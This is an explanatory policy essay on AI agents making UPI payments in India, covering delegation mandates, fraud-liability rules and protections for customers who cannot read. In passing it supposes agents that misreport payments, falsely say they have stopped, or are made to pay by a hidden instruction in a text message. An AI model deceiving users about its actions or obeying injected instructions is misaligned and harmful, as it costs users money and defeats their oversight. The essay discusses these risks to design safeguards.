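India already has two kinds of mandate that an agent could use. NPCI created the first, UPI Circle, for people who still paid in cash because they did not manage their money through an account of their own. NPCI's *Introduction of “UPI Circle”* (2024) lets an account holder delegate payments to up to five other people. With partial delegation, the other person starts a payment and the account holder completes it with the PIN. With full delegation, the other person can pay alone, up to 5,000 rupees at a time and 15,000 a month. The account holder can see these payments in the app and on the bank statement.

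A family can set this up in either direction. A son who reads well could link his mother to his account and complete the payments she starts. Each payment would then get a second check, but the money would be in his name. If she instead linked him to her account, he could spend 15,000 rupees of her money a month, and she might never read the list of his payments in her app.

In October 2025 NPCI allowed software to take the second person's place. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Delegated Payments On UPI Rails* (2025), a law firm's summary of the rules, gives the same limits of 5,000 and 15,000 rupees. Software may pay only merchants in India, so an agent could pay the grocer but not Ramesh. The account holder approves the link with two-factor authentication while the two devices are close together, and the software can spend no more than 5,000 rupees in its first 24 hours. The bank must check the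 identity of the device and the user before each payment. NPCI had not yet listed the devices it would permit when Khaitan & Co wrote.

Reserve Pay, the second kind, came out the same month. The customer uses her PIN to block a sum in her account, and the business can then collect from it in several debits without the PIN, according to Razorpay's *UPI Reserve Pay*. A block can hold up to 10,000 rupees (about $105) and last up to 90 days. Customers can also place a block on a credit card or credit line, so a bad mandate could leave someone in debt.

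| | UPI Circle, with software as the delegate | Reserve Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive money | Any merchant in India | The business the customer made the block for |
| Most in one payment | 5,000 rupees | The whole block |
| Most in total | 15,000 rupees a month | 10,000 rupees per block |
| When it ends | When the account holder removes the link | After 90 days, or when the money runs out |
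| Notice before each debit | None required by the rules as summarised | None |

With UPI Autopay, the older system for regular bills, customers get a notice before each debit. Pine Labs' *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs* confirms that Reserve Pay does not require this notice. It also tells merchants that customers will find no cancel button in their UPI app and must ask the merchant to release the blocked money. NPCI's *UPI Reserve Pay Guidelines* require the merchant's own app to let customers change or cancel the block. But customers must then cancel through the business that profits from the block, in an app they may barely know.

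### A national protocol on hold

NPCI planned to build on both tools with the Unified Agent Protocol. Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Allow AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*, a Reuters story from early September 2026, described a system that lets customers set when and how much an agent pays, with spending limits, identity checks and a record of what the agent did. Small, frequent purchases such as groceries would probably come first. Reuters' sources said the limits on Reserve Pay might change for agents.

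NPCI was due to launch the protocol at a conference in Mumbai on 10 September. Late the evening before, it told the industry that the launch was off, according to five people cited in Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). The protocol needs clearance from the RBI, and NPCI was expected to spend a few more months on user protection, liability when agents go rogue, and governance standards.

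NPCI does not appear to have set a new date since. Business Standard's *BFSI Summit* (2026) reported that executives from Amazon Pay, Visa and the payments firm Juspay were still asking for clear liability rules in late October. On 7 December, the RBI published a speech by its deputy governor, Swaminathan J, that made its thinking a little clearer. According to Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026), he asked whether a customer who tells an assistant to analyse her monthly spending has also authorised it to move her money. He wants banks to establish what each agent may do, enforce those limits, and give customers effective ways to monitor, restrict or revoke the agent's authority. A list of payments on a screen would not be an effective way for a customer who can't read it to monitor an agent.

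### What the customer signs

Pine Labs, an Indian payments company, had already acted on its own by launching P3P in June 2026. P3P lets an agent complete UPI payments after a single approval. "No human authentication. No interruption. No friction," the company said in *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026). The customer approves blocking money in advance, through either Reserve Pay or a One Time Mandate, and the agent then chooses and pays. The first business to use P3P was Gullak, a savings platform whose agent buys gold when the price reaches the customer's target.

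Pine Labs describes the customer as being in "absolute control", with a partner service, Grantex, keeping the agent within its bounds. But in its developer instructions, *P3P Client and Server SDKs*, the agent's own spending limit is optional, to be added "if you want bounded payments". Without it, the main protection is the amount blocked at the bank.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records consent more thoroughly. In the original design, a shopper who is present signs the final basket, with its items and price. A shopper who will be absent signs her instructions beforehand, including conditions such as a price limit and an expiry time. The digital signature is a code that lets others verify who signed and detect any change to the text. It could settle an argument about whether the agent went beyond its instructions, but it can't show that the shopper understood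 them.

None of these systems seems to let a customer give a mandate by speaking. Razorpay lists voice ordering among the uses of Reserve Pay, but only after the customer has set up the block with her PIN. A woman could therefore order flour by voice, but she would still have to agree to the block on a screen, which is the harder step to understand and the one where she most needs help. A bank could read the terms aloud from its own record and keep a recording of her answer, but it is unclear whether anyone has built this.

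### What a labourer could lose

The caps look modest to an office worker in Mumbai but large to a migrant worker earning 100 to 200 rupees a day, like the one the head of Bhashini described to ThePrint.

| Permission | Rupees | Days' earnings at 200 a day | Days' earnings at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razorpay's example of a monthly grocery block | 2,000 | 10 | 20 |
| One payment through UPI Circle | 5,000 | 25 | 50 |
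| A full Reserve Pay block | 10,000 | 50 | 100 |
| One agent on UPI Circle for a month | 15,000 | 75 | 150 |

Few people on such wages keep 10,000 rupees in the bank, so their balance would often be the real cap, unless the block is on a credit line. The 24-hour limit on new UPI Circle links gives this worker almost no protection, because 5,000 rupees may be all he has. Even when nothing goes wrong, he can't spend money blocked for groceries on medicine or send it home to his family until the merchant releases it or the block expires.

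His loss also depends on how soon he finds out. Suppose he has blocked the full 10,000 rupees, and a faulty agent spends 300 a day on things he never ordered.

| When he learns of it | Loss with a 10,000-rupee block | Loss with a 1,000-rupee block |
|---|---|---|
| The bank tells him by phone the same evening | 300 | 300 |
| A nephew reads his messages after two weeks | 4,200 | 1,000 |
| When the block is empty | 10,000, on day 34 | 1,000, on day 4 |

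A reader who glances at his messages is in the first row without help from the bank. For someone who can't read, the low cap gives protection in place of the messages, and a daily call protects him better than the cap does.

### The case for asking less often

Many frauds work by getting the victim to approve a payment, so each approval request gives a fraudster an opportunity. A woman whose agent pays her regular bills under a mandate rarely has to enter her PIN, so a stranger who asks her to enter it is asking for something unusual. She also avoids the habit of agreeing without listening. She is unlikely to listen closely to 60 read-backs a month, but she might well spend ten minutes on one mandate in a bank branch with her sister beside her. If the agent can pay only her grocer and the electricity company, a thief can't use it to pay himself, however well he imitates her son.

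That protection is weaker than it looks because the mandate restricts only payments made by the agent. The caller can still ask her to make an ordinary payment with her PIN. A list of approved payees protects her from him only if the bank also limits the payments she makes herself, for example by holding first payments to new people.

He could also ask her to approve a mandate. If he told her to "enter your PIN to receive your refund", her PIN would then authorize a series of debits instead of one. A thief would need a merchant account in one of the categories Reserve Pay permits, which include grocers, pharmacies and taxis. This makes the trick harder, but a thief who controls a real shop's account could still do it.

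### The case against a single consent

A person approving a one-off payment has to check only the payee and the amount, but a mandate has about six facts to check: who may collect, the limit per payment, the total limit, the end date, what the agent may buy, and how to stop it. Smalle's experiment on memory for spoken lists gives some reason to think that people who never learned to read would forget more of these than others.

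She also has to agree to purchases that nobody has chosen yet. "Shall I buy what the house needs?" sounds harmless but could cover almost anything. Two months later she may have forgotten that she said yes, and because the debits don't require her PIN, nothing reminds her.

Mistakes in a mandate also repeat. If the agent hears "nine hundred" instead of "five hundred" for a single payment, she loses 400 rupees. If it mishears a weekly allowance the same way, she could lose 400 rupees a week, or 5,200 over 13 weeks.

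Fraud can also happen when the agent is not at fault. NPCI requires the two devices to be close together when the customer links them, which stops a distant thief but not a nephew who is in the room and knows her PIN.

No experiment seems to have compared the two approaches with people who have limited literacy, or asked them a week later what they had agreed to. Much of the disagreement is probably about how broad the mandate is. Permission to pay the electricity company up to 500 rupees each month is about as easy to understand as a single payment, and it removes a dozen approvals a year. Permission to shop for the household for 90 days is harder to understand. The first argument is stronger for narrow mandates and the second for broad ones, and P3P and the planned protocol are moving towards broad ones.

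### Limits that answer each worry

| Worry | Limit that would help | What India's tools offer now |
|---|---|---|
| One mistake costs months of pay | A low cap, set by default as a few days' earnings | The customer can choose less than the maximum |
| A thief or faulty agent pays a stranger | Approved payees only | Reserve Pay ties the block to a business; UPI Circle lets software pay any merchant |
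| Nobody notices wrong debits | A spoken summary every day | Written records in an app |
| The customer can't find the cancel button | Cancellation by voice | Screens in the merchant's app or the UPI app |

The default spending limit matters more than the maximum for someone who can't read the settings. If an app suggests 10,000 rupees and a shop assistant presses "continue" for her, her right to choose a lower limit doesn't help her.

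The daily summary has to come from the bank, because an agent that reports a payment it never made could also leave out a real one. A short call could say, "Your agent spent 140 rupees today at Gupta Stores. 260 rupees are left. Press 2 to stop your agent." Like the bank's call-backs, it should ask the person to press a key and never ask for a PIN.

Cancelling a mandate should be easier than granting one. The bank can accept a cancellation without a PIN and require a PIN to restart the mandate, because if someone cancels it by imitating her voice, the worst result is usually an unpaid order and some annoyance. She should cancel directly with the bank, because the agent may falsely tell her that it has stopped.

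UPI Help, which NPCI launched in October 2025, may already do part of this. FinTech BizNews' *New Gen Digital Payment Initiatives Unveiled* (2025) describes it as an AI service that assists with payments, mandates and disputes. Angel One's *NPCI Launches UPI Help to Simplify Digital Payment Dispute Resolution* (2025) adds that users can view, change or cancel mandates there, but the article's examples are recurring payments, so the service may not cover Reserve Pay blocks. It is also unclear whether the RBI's proposed Stop Switch would halt an agent's debits from money already blocked.

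## Who bears the loss, and what does the law require?

Spending limits and easy cancellation reduce losses, but somebody still has to bear the rest. Whether a victim gets her money back depends mostly on whether the law treats the payment as her own.

### When a deceived "yes" counts as approval

If a thief steals a woman's phone, guesses her PIN and sends himself 5,000 rupees, the payment is unauthorised because she never agreed to it. Banks in many countries have to refund such payments unless the customer was careless. If he instead phones her, poses as her son and persuades her to send the money, that is authorised payment fraud, and she usually bears the loss.

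Sharma and colleagues explain in their submission for VOICE that "authorised" describes only the technical fact that the customer entered the PIN. Britain's Supreme Court took a similar view in 2023, in a case where fraudsters had persuaded a couple to send £700,000 abroad. It held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's order promptly, even if someone tricked the customer into giving it.

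VOICE argues that a person who acts out of fear or deception has not meaningfully authorised anything. Contract law partly supports this view, since it generally lets people undo an agreement they made because of a lie. But this gives the victim a claim against the liar, who has vanished, and not against a bank that acted in good faith. Consumer groups therefore want refund rules instead of relying on the courts.

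A voice agent could make it harder for a customer to dispute a payment she was tricked into approving. The bank may hold a recording in which she hears "5,000 rupees to Sunita Devi" and answers "yes", followed by a correct PIN. The recording wouldn't capture a scammer on her other phone telling her what to say.

### India's rules from January 2027

India's current limits on customer liability date from 2017 and deal mainly with unauthorised payments. The Reserve Bank of India's *RBI Issues Amendment Directions on ‘Review of Framework of Limiting Customer Liability’* (2026) announced their replacement in June. The new rules cover seven kinds of bank and apply to payments made on or after 1 January 2027. The 2017 rules still apply to earlier payments.

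The details below come from the Reserve Bank of India's *Local Area Banks* directions (2026), the version for small regional lenders. These directions divide losses by who was at fault.

| Who was at fault | What the customer gets back | When she must report it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | Everything | No deadline |
| An app, payment firm or phone company (a "third-party breach") | Everything | Within five days; after that, the bank's own policy decides |
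| The customer | Part of a small loss, once in her life | Within five days, to the bank and to the police portal or the 1930 helpline |

The bank has to prove that the customer was at fault. *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026), a guide by the law firm Economic Laws Practice, describes two recent cases. The Bombay High Court ordered HDFC Bank to repay about 38 lakh rupees (3.8 million) to a customer whose phone number thieves had taken over, and held that a correct one-time password did not prove he had been careless. The Rajasthan High Court upheld a similar refund by IDBI Bank. The average UPI fraud loss, 7,500 rupees, is too small to be worth a court case, so a labourer will rarely get further than the bank's own decision.

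The partial compensation applies to losses of up to 50,000 rupees and covers 85% of the customer's net loss or 25,000 rupees, whichever is less. On a loss of 7,500 rupees, she would receive 6,375. The Reserve Bank would pay 4,875 of that, and her bank and the bank that received the money would pay 750 each. She would lose 1,125 rupees, which is six to eleven days' pay for someone earning 100 to 200 rupees a day, compared with 38 to 75 days' pay without compensation. The limit should cover most victims, since TaxGuru reports that the Reserve Bank's governor put about 65% of digital frauds below 50,000 rupees.

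### The clause that disappeared

The Reserve Bank of India's March draft, *Commercial Banks* (2026), counted three kinds of payment as fraudulent even though they had passed the bank's checks. The final rules keep only two.

| What the fraudster does | March draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gets her PIN and makes the payment himself | Fraud | Fraud |
| Threatens her until she pays | Fraud | Fraud |
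| Tricks her into willingly paying someone posing as a legitimate recipient | Fraud | No longer mentioned |

Most of the schemes in the earlier sections belong in the last row. The man in Kolkata who sent 95,990 rupees to a supposed acquaintance was deceived but not threatened. The final definition covers approval given "under coercion or duress", which does not include being persuaded by a friendly voice with a sad story. The central bank's press release attributes the changes in general to feedback on the draft and does not explain this one.

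Economic Laws Practice reads the final text more generously, as covering impersonation and other social engineering. Banks may well disagree, because dropping a clause usually suggests the drafters did not want it. If the narrow reading wins, a woman who keeps her PIN secret but sends the money herself, believing she is helping her son, might get nothing, even though a woman who tells a caller her PIN, which the rules define as careless, can claim 85% of a small loss.

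VOICE had instead objected to calling such payments "authorised" and wanted deception to be a separate fraud category. It had also asked for protection for the self-employed, and the final rules improve on the draft by extending compensation to sole proprietors such as street vendors.

### What a customer who cannot read would have to do

The final rules keep the clause that makes a customer negligent if she ignores a "specific, directed and clear" scam warning from the bank. A customer who can't read the warning has a decent argument that it wasn't clear to her, and the bank has the burden of proof. But no court has ruled on this argument, and the bank can easily show that it sent the message. VOICE wants the rules to accept only distinctive warnings, such as a coloured pop-up that makes the phone vibrate, or an automated confirmation call. The call would be far better for this customer,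 because she can't read the pop-up and the vibration would only alert her that something is wrong.

Sharing a PIN, "whether intentionally or otherwise", also counts as negligence. This rule is strict for people who depend on a helper to use the phone. If a shop agent enters a customer's PIN for her and later steals from her, the bank can treat the loss as her fault.

Banks must send a text message for every payment above 500 rupees, with details such as the amount and payee. They don't have to send one for the payment of exactly 500 rupees to Ramesh, and they don't have to read any of these messages aloud to customers. Economic Laws Practice warns that banks may treat a customer's failure to check her alerts as evidence of negligence.

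A customer can report a fraud by phone or at her branch without reading or writing. But the final rules keep the draft's five-day reporting deadline, although VOICE asked for the five days to start when she discovers the fraud. To claim compensation, she must then sign a written form that includes a complaint number and her customer code, and promise to repay the money if the bank later finds the claim false. The bank may take 45 days to decide and another five to pay.

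She also has to decide whether to claim at all, because if she collects 2,550 rupees for a loss of 3,000, she can never claim for a larger one. VOICE wants this lifetime limit replaced by one that resets every three years, so that someone who claimed in 2026 could claim again after a deepfake fraud in 2030. But the scheme covers only frauds in its first year, so nobody will be able to claim for a 2030 fraud unless the central bank extends it.

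### The Supreme Court's order

On 29 October 2026, in a case about "digital arrest" scams, India's Supreme Court ordered that the central bank's rules must make banks repay at least the full loss if the fraud resulted from the banks' own lack of diligence (The New Indian Express, *Banks must compensate digital fraud victims for loss if due-diligence failure established*, 2026). In these scams, callers pose as police officers and keep frightened victims on the phone until they pay. Chief Justice Surya Kant said that banks would "never mend their ways" without a penal direction.

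The order tells the regulator what to put in its rules, but it does not yet give victims anything to claim. The court also wanted banks to suspend payments that don't fit a customer's usual pattern, and to check some of them in person. That would help people who can't read warnings, because the bank would notice the unusual payments for them.

On 27 November the central bank finalised a procedure for temporarily holding money linked to suspected fraud. EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026) reports that it takes effect in July 2027, although banks may adopt it earlier. The proposal before the court had a start date of 31 December 2026.

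### Britain, Singapore and Kenya

Britain has gone furthest in refunding people who were tricked into paying. Since October 2024, banks have had to repay victims of fraudulent domestic transfers up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five working days. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. A bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning.

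Neither exception applies to a vulnerable customer whose circumstances made it harder to protect herself from that fraud. The financial regulator's guidance on vulnerability covers poor literacy and numeracy. A British customer who couldn't read the warning should therefore get all her money back if the bank finds out she can't read. People often hide this, so a bank that never asks may treat her as careless. Overall, banks repaid about 88% of the money lost in eligible cases in the first nine months, according to the Payment Systems Regulator.

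Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, assigns losses according to whether banks and phone companies met their duties. Banks must send instant alerts, run a 24-hour reporting line and apply the 12-hour restrictions on risky steps. Phone companies must filter scam texts. If the bank failed in a duty, it pays the whole loss. If only the phone company failed, it pays. If neither failed, the customer bears the loss.

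The framework applies only to phishing in which the victim enters her details on a fake website and the thief then makes the payment. It excludes payments the victim makes herself and cases where she gives her details over the phone. It therefore covers fraud by text and website, which people with limited literacy are less likely to fall for, but not fraud by phone call. A bank also meets its duty by sending the victim a written alert, even if she cannot read it.

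Kenya does not appear to require mobile money companies to refund customers who were deceived into paying. M-PESA customers who send money to the wrong number can request a reversal by forwarding the confirmation text to a short number, but this works only if the money is still in the recipient's account. A fraudster will normally have withdrawn it. Someone who can't read also has to quickly find the right message in a full inbox.

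| | Would she get back money she sent to a cloned voice? | Does it matter that she couldn't read the warning? |
|---|---|---|
| India, from 2027 | Unclear; at most 85% of a small loss if the bank proves negligence | She can argue that the warning wasn't clear |
| Britain | Usually, up to £85,000 | Yes, it protects her if the bank knows |
| Singapore | No | No |
| Kenya | Only if the recipient hasn't withdrawn it | No |

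### When the agent got it wrong

Refund rules are designed for fraud, and most of them fit badly when the agent itself makes the mistake. In Britain, for example, the refund duty does not cover ordinary errors. A bank that pays the account number on the order has carried out the order correctly, even if the number was wrong, and only has to make a reasonable effort to recover the money. A customer whose agent misheard one digit would therefore have no right to a refund from the bank.

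India's new rules may offer a route to compensation. They treat a payment as unauthorised if it results from a third-party breach, which includes a "deficiency" in an app or other payment firm. An agent that tells the user it is paying 500 rupees to Ramesh but orders a payment of 5,000 to Suresh Traders looks clearly deficient. The rules were not written with AI agents in mind, so the table is a guess at how they would apply.

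| What went wrong | Who would probably bear the loss | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misheard her and read the wrong order back correctly, and she said yes | The customer | She approved what she heard |
| The agent read back one order and sent another | The app or the bank | Showing what she heard |
| A hidden instruction in a text message made the agent pay | Probably the app or the bank | The app may blame the message's sender |
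| The agent bought the wrong thing within its spending limit | Unclear | The bank saw a valid payment |

The March draft would have settled part of the last case against the customer, because it treated a payment by a third party under a mandate as authorised. The final rules drop that definition without replacing it. According to Business Standard, payment systems still have to work out who is accountable when an agent exceeds its authority, and one of the newspaper's sources said that today's guidelines assume a human user. NPCI's work on a protocol for agents may eventually answer that question.

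A Canadian case shows why customers need a record of what an automated agent tells them. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, but in 2024 a small-claims tribunal disagreed and awarded him about C$800. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation. A passenger who heard the same promise by phone would have had only their word as evidence, unless the company had kept a recording and shared it with them.

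The company that made the language model is the least likely to pay. The customer has no contract with it, and she would have to show that the fault was in the model rather than in the speech recognition or the app around it. The bank or app provider could try to recover the money from the developer under their contract. Europe's new product liability law, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not cover a payment to the wrong person. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

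Customers would find it simplest to claim from one place, such as their bank, and let the firms settle afterwards who bears the loss. India's rules already work this way for third-party breaches if the customer reports within five days. But a customer who relies on a voice agent's word that her electricity bill is paid may not learn otherwise for a month.

### Laws about the voice itself

Other laws apply before any money moves. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation" and distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Limited literacy is not on that list, so a victim would have to argue that it is part of her social or economic situation. She would also have to show that significant harm was likely, and a lender could reply that an extra 2,000 rupees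 on a loan is not significant, although it might be ten days' pay.

Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required that people be told when they are talking to an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The people who answered Medhi's recorded voice with "What, Sir?" were observant enough, but they had never heard of such a system. A designer who relies on the exception will fail to tell people like them that they are talking to an AI.

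Neither rule protects a customer in Bihar, because the Act covers systems used in the EU. India's closest equivalent is a set of 2023 consumer guidelines against "dark patterns", deceptive designs such as false urgency. They were written for apps and websites, and it is uncertain whether they cover a voice agent that falsely says "this offer ends tonight" on a phone call.

India's 2026 amendments to its IT Rules strengthened the requirements for labelling and tracing synthetic content, as Seth notes. Audio must be labelled with a spoken announcement at the start, which is the right approach because a written label on a video or voice note is useless to someone who can't read it. A written label may even mislead them, because a badge in a corner of the screen can look like a mark of approval. But the rules are aimed at online platforms and the tools they offer, and a thief who phones with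 a cloned voice will not announce that the voice is synthetic.

American law regulates the call rather than its content. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent. It later fined the political consultant behind the fake Biden call $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million because it had vouched for the caller's numbers without proper checks. Pressure on phone companies probably does more for people with limited literacy than any label, because they don't have to understand a call that is blocked. But regulators can fine an identifiable consultant more easily than a gang abroad.

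Voice-cloning companies could also prevent some fraud by checking that the person whose voice they copy has agreed. In 2025 the American group Consumer Reports tested six of them. Four asked the user only to tick a box or make a similar declaration. The other two had stronger checks, but one of these, which required a live recording, accepted audio played from a computer. Asking the speaker to read out a random sentence would be a better check, though a thief could pass it using a clone made with another company's software. When people run cloning software on their own computers, no company can check for consent.

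### Should the provider always pay?

Under strict liability, the provider must repay the victim however careful it was. *Supreme Court Says Banks Must Compensate Cyber Fraud Victims* (Jain, 2026) uses the term for the Indian order, but the court tied repayment to a failure of diligence, which is a weaker duty. Britain's rule is much closer to strict liability.

The main argument for strict liability is that banks can prevent fraud, while customers can do little about it. Banks see thousands of accounts, can slow down a suspicious payment and decide who may open the account that receives the money. They will spend more on prevention if they bear the losses. Under India's compensation scheme, the customer's bank pays only 750 rupees of a 7,500-rupee fraud, so it has little financial reason to spend more than 750 rupees preventing one. Under strict liability, it would bear the full 7,500 rupees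 and have reason to spend up to ten times as much.

The British evidence is encouraging but limited. Reported cases fell by about a fifth in 2024, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, but the refund duty applied only in the last three months of that year. The money lost rose by 12% in the first half of 2025. Nobody can yet separate the effect of the rule from changes in fraudsters' behaviour.

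One argument against requiring full refunds for fraud victims is that banks may decide poor customers are not worth the risk. A rough calculation suggests this worry is real. Reported UPI fraud came to about 1,226 crore rupees in the latest year, or 22 rupees for each of the 555 million users. If a bank earns 3% a year on deposits, an account holding 1,000 rupees brings in 30. Full refunds would take most of that, and if refunds led three times as many victims to come forward, the bank would lose money on the account. These figures may overstate the cost, since the poorest customers have less to lose and banks could prevent some of the fraud. No study seems to have measured whether banks have turned such people away.

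Banks are more likely to refuse payments than to turn away customers. A bank that pays for every mistake will block more transfers. Customers who can read can clear a block by answering a question in the app, but those who can't may lose a day's pay visiting the branch. British payment firms lobbied hard over the cost before the refund rule began, and the regulator cut the maximum refund from £415,000 to £85,000.

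The other worry is false claims. Two friends in India could pretend that one had defrauded the other of 29,412 rupees, keep the money and collect 25,000 in compensation. The rules make this risky, though not impossible, because both banks can see where the money went, and the claimant has to report a crime and can claim only once. Britain's £100 deduction is partly meant to discourage carelessness and small false claims. Reported cases there have fallen, which is some evidence against a surge in false claims, though the figures cover only the rule's first months.
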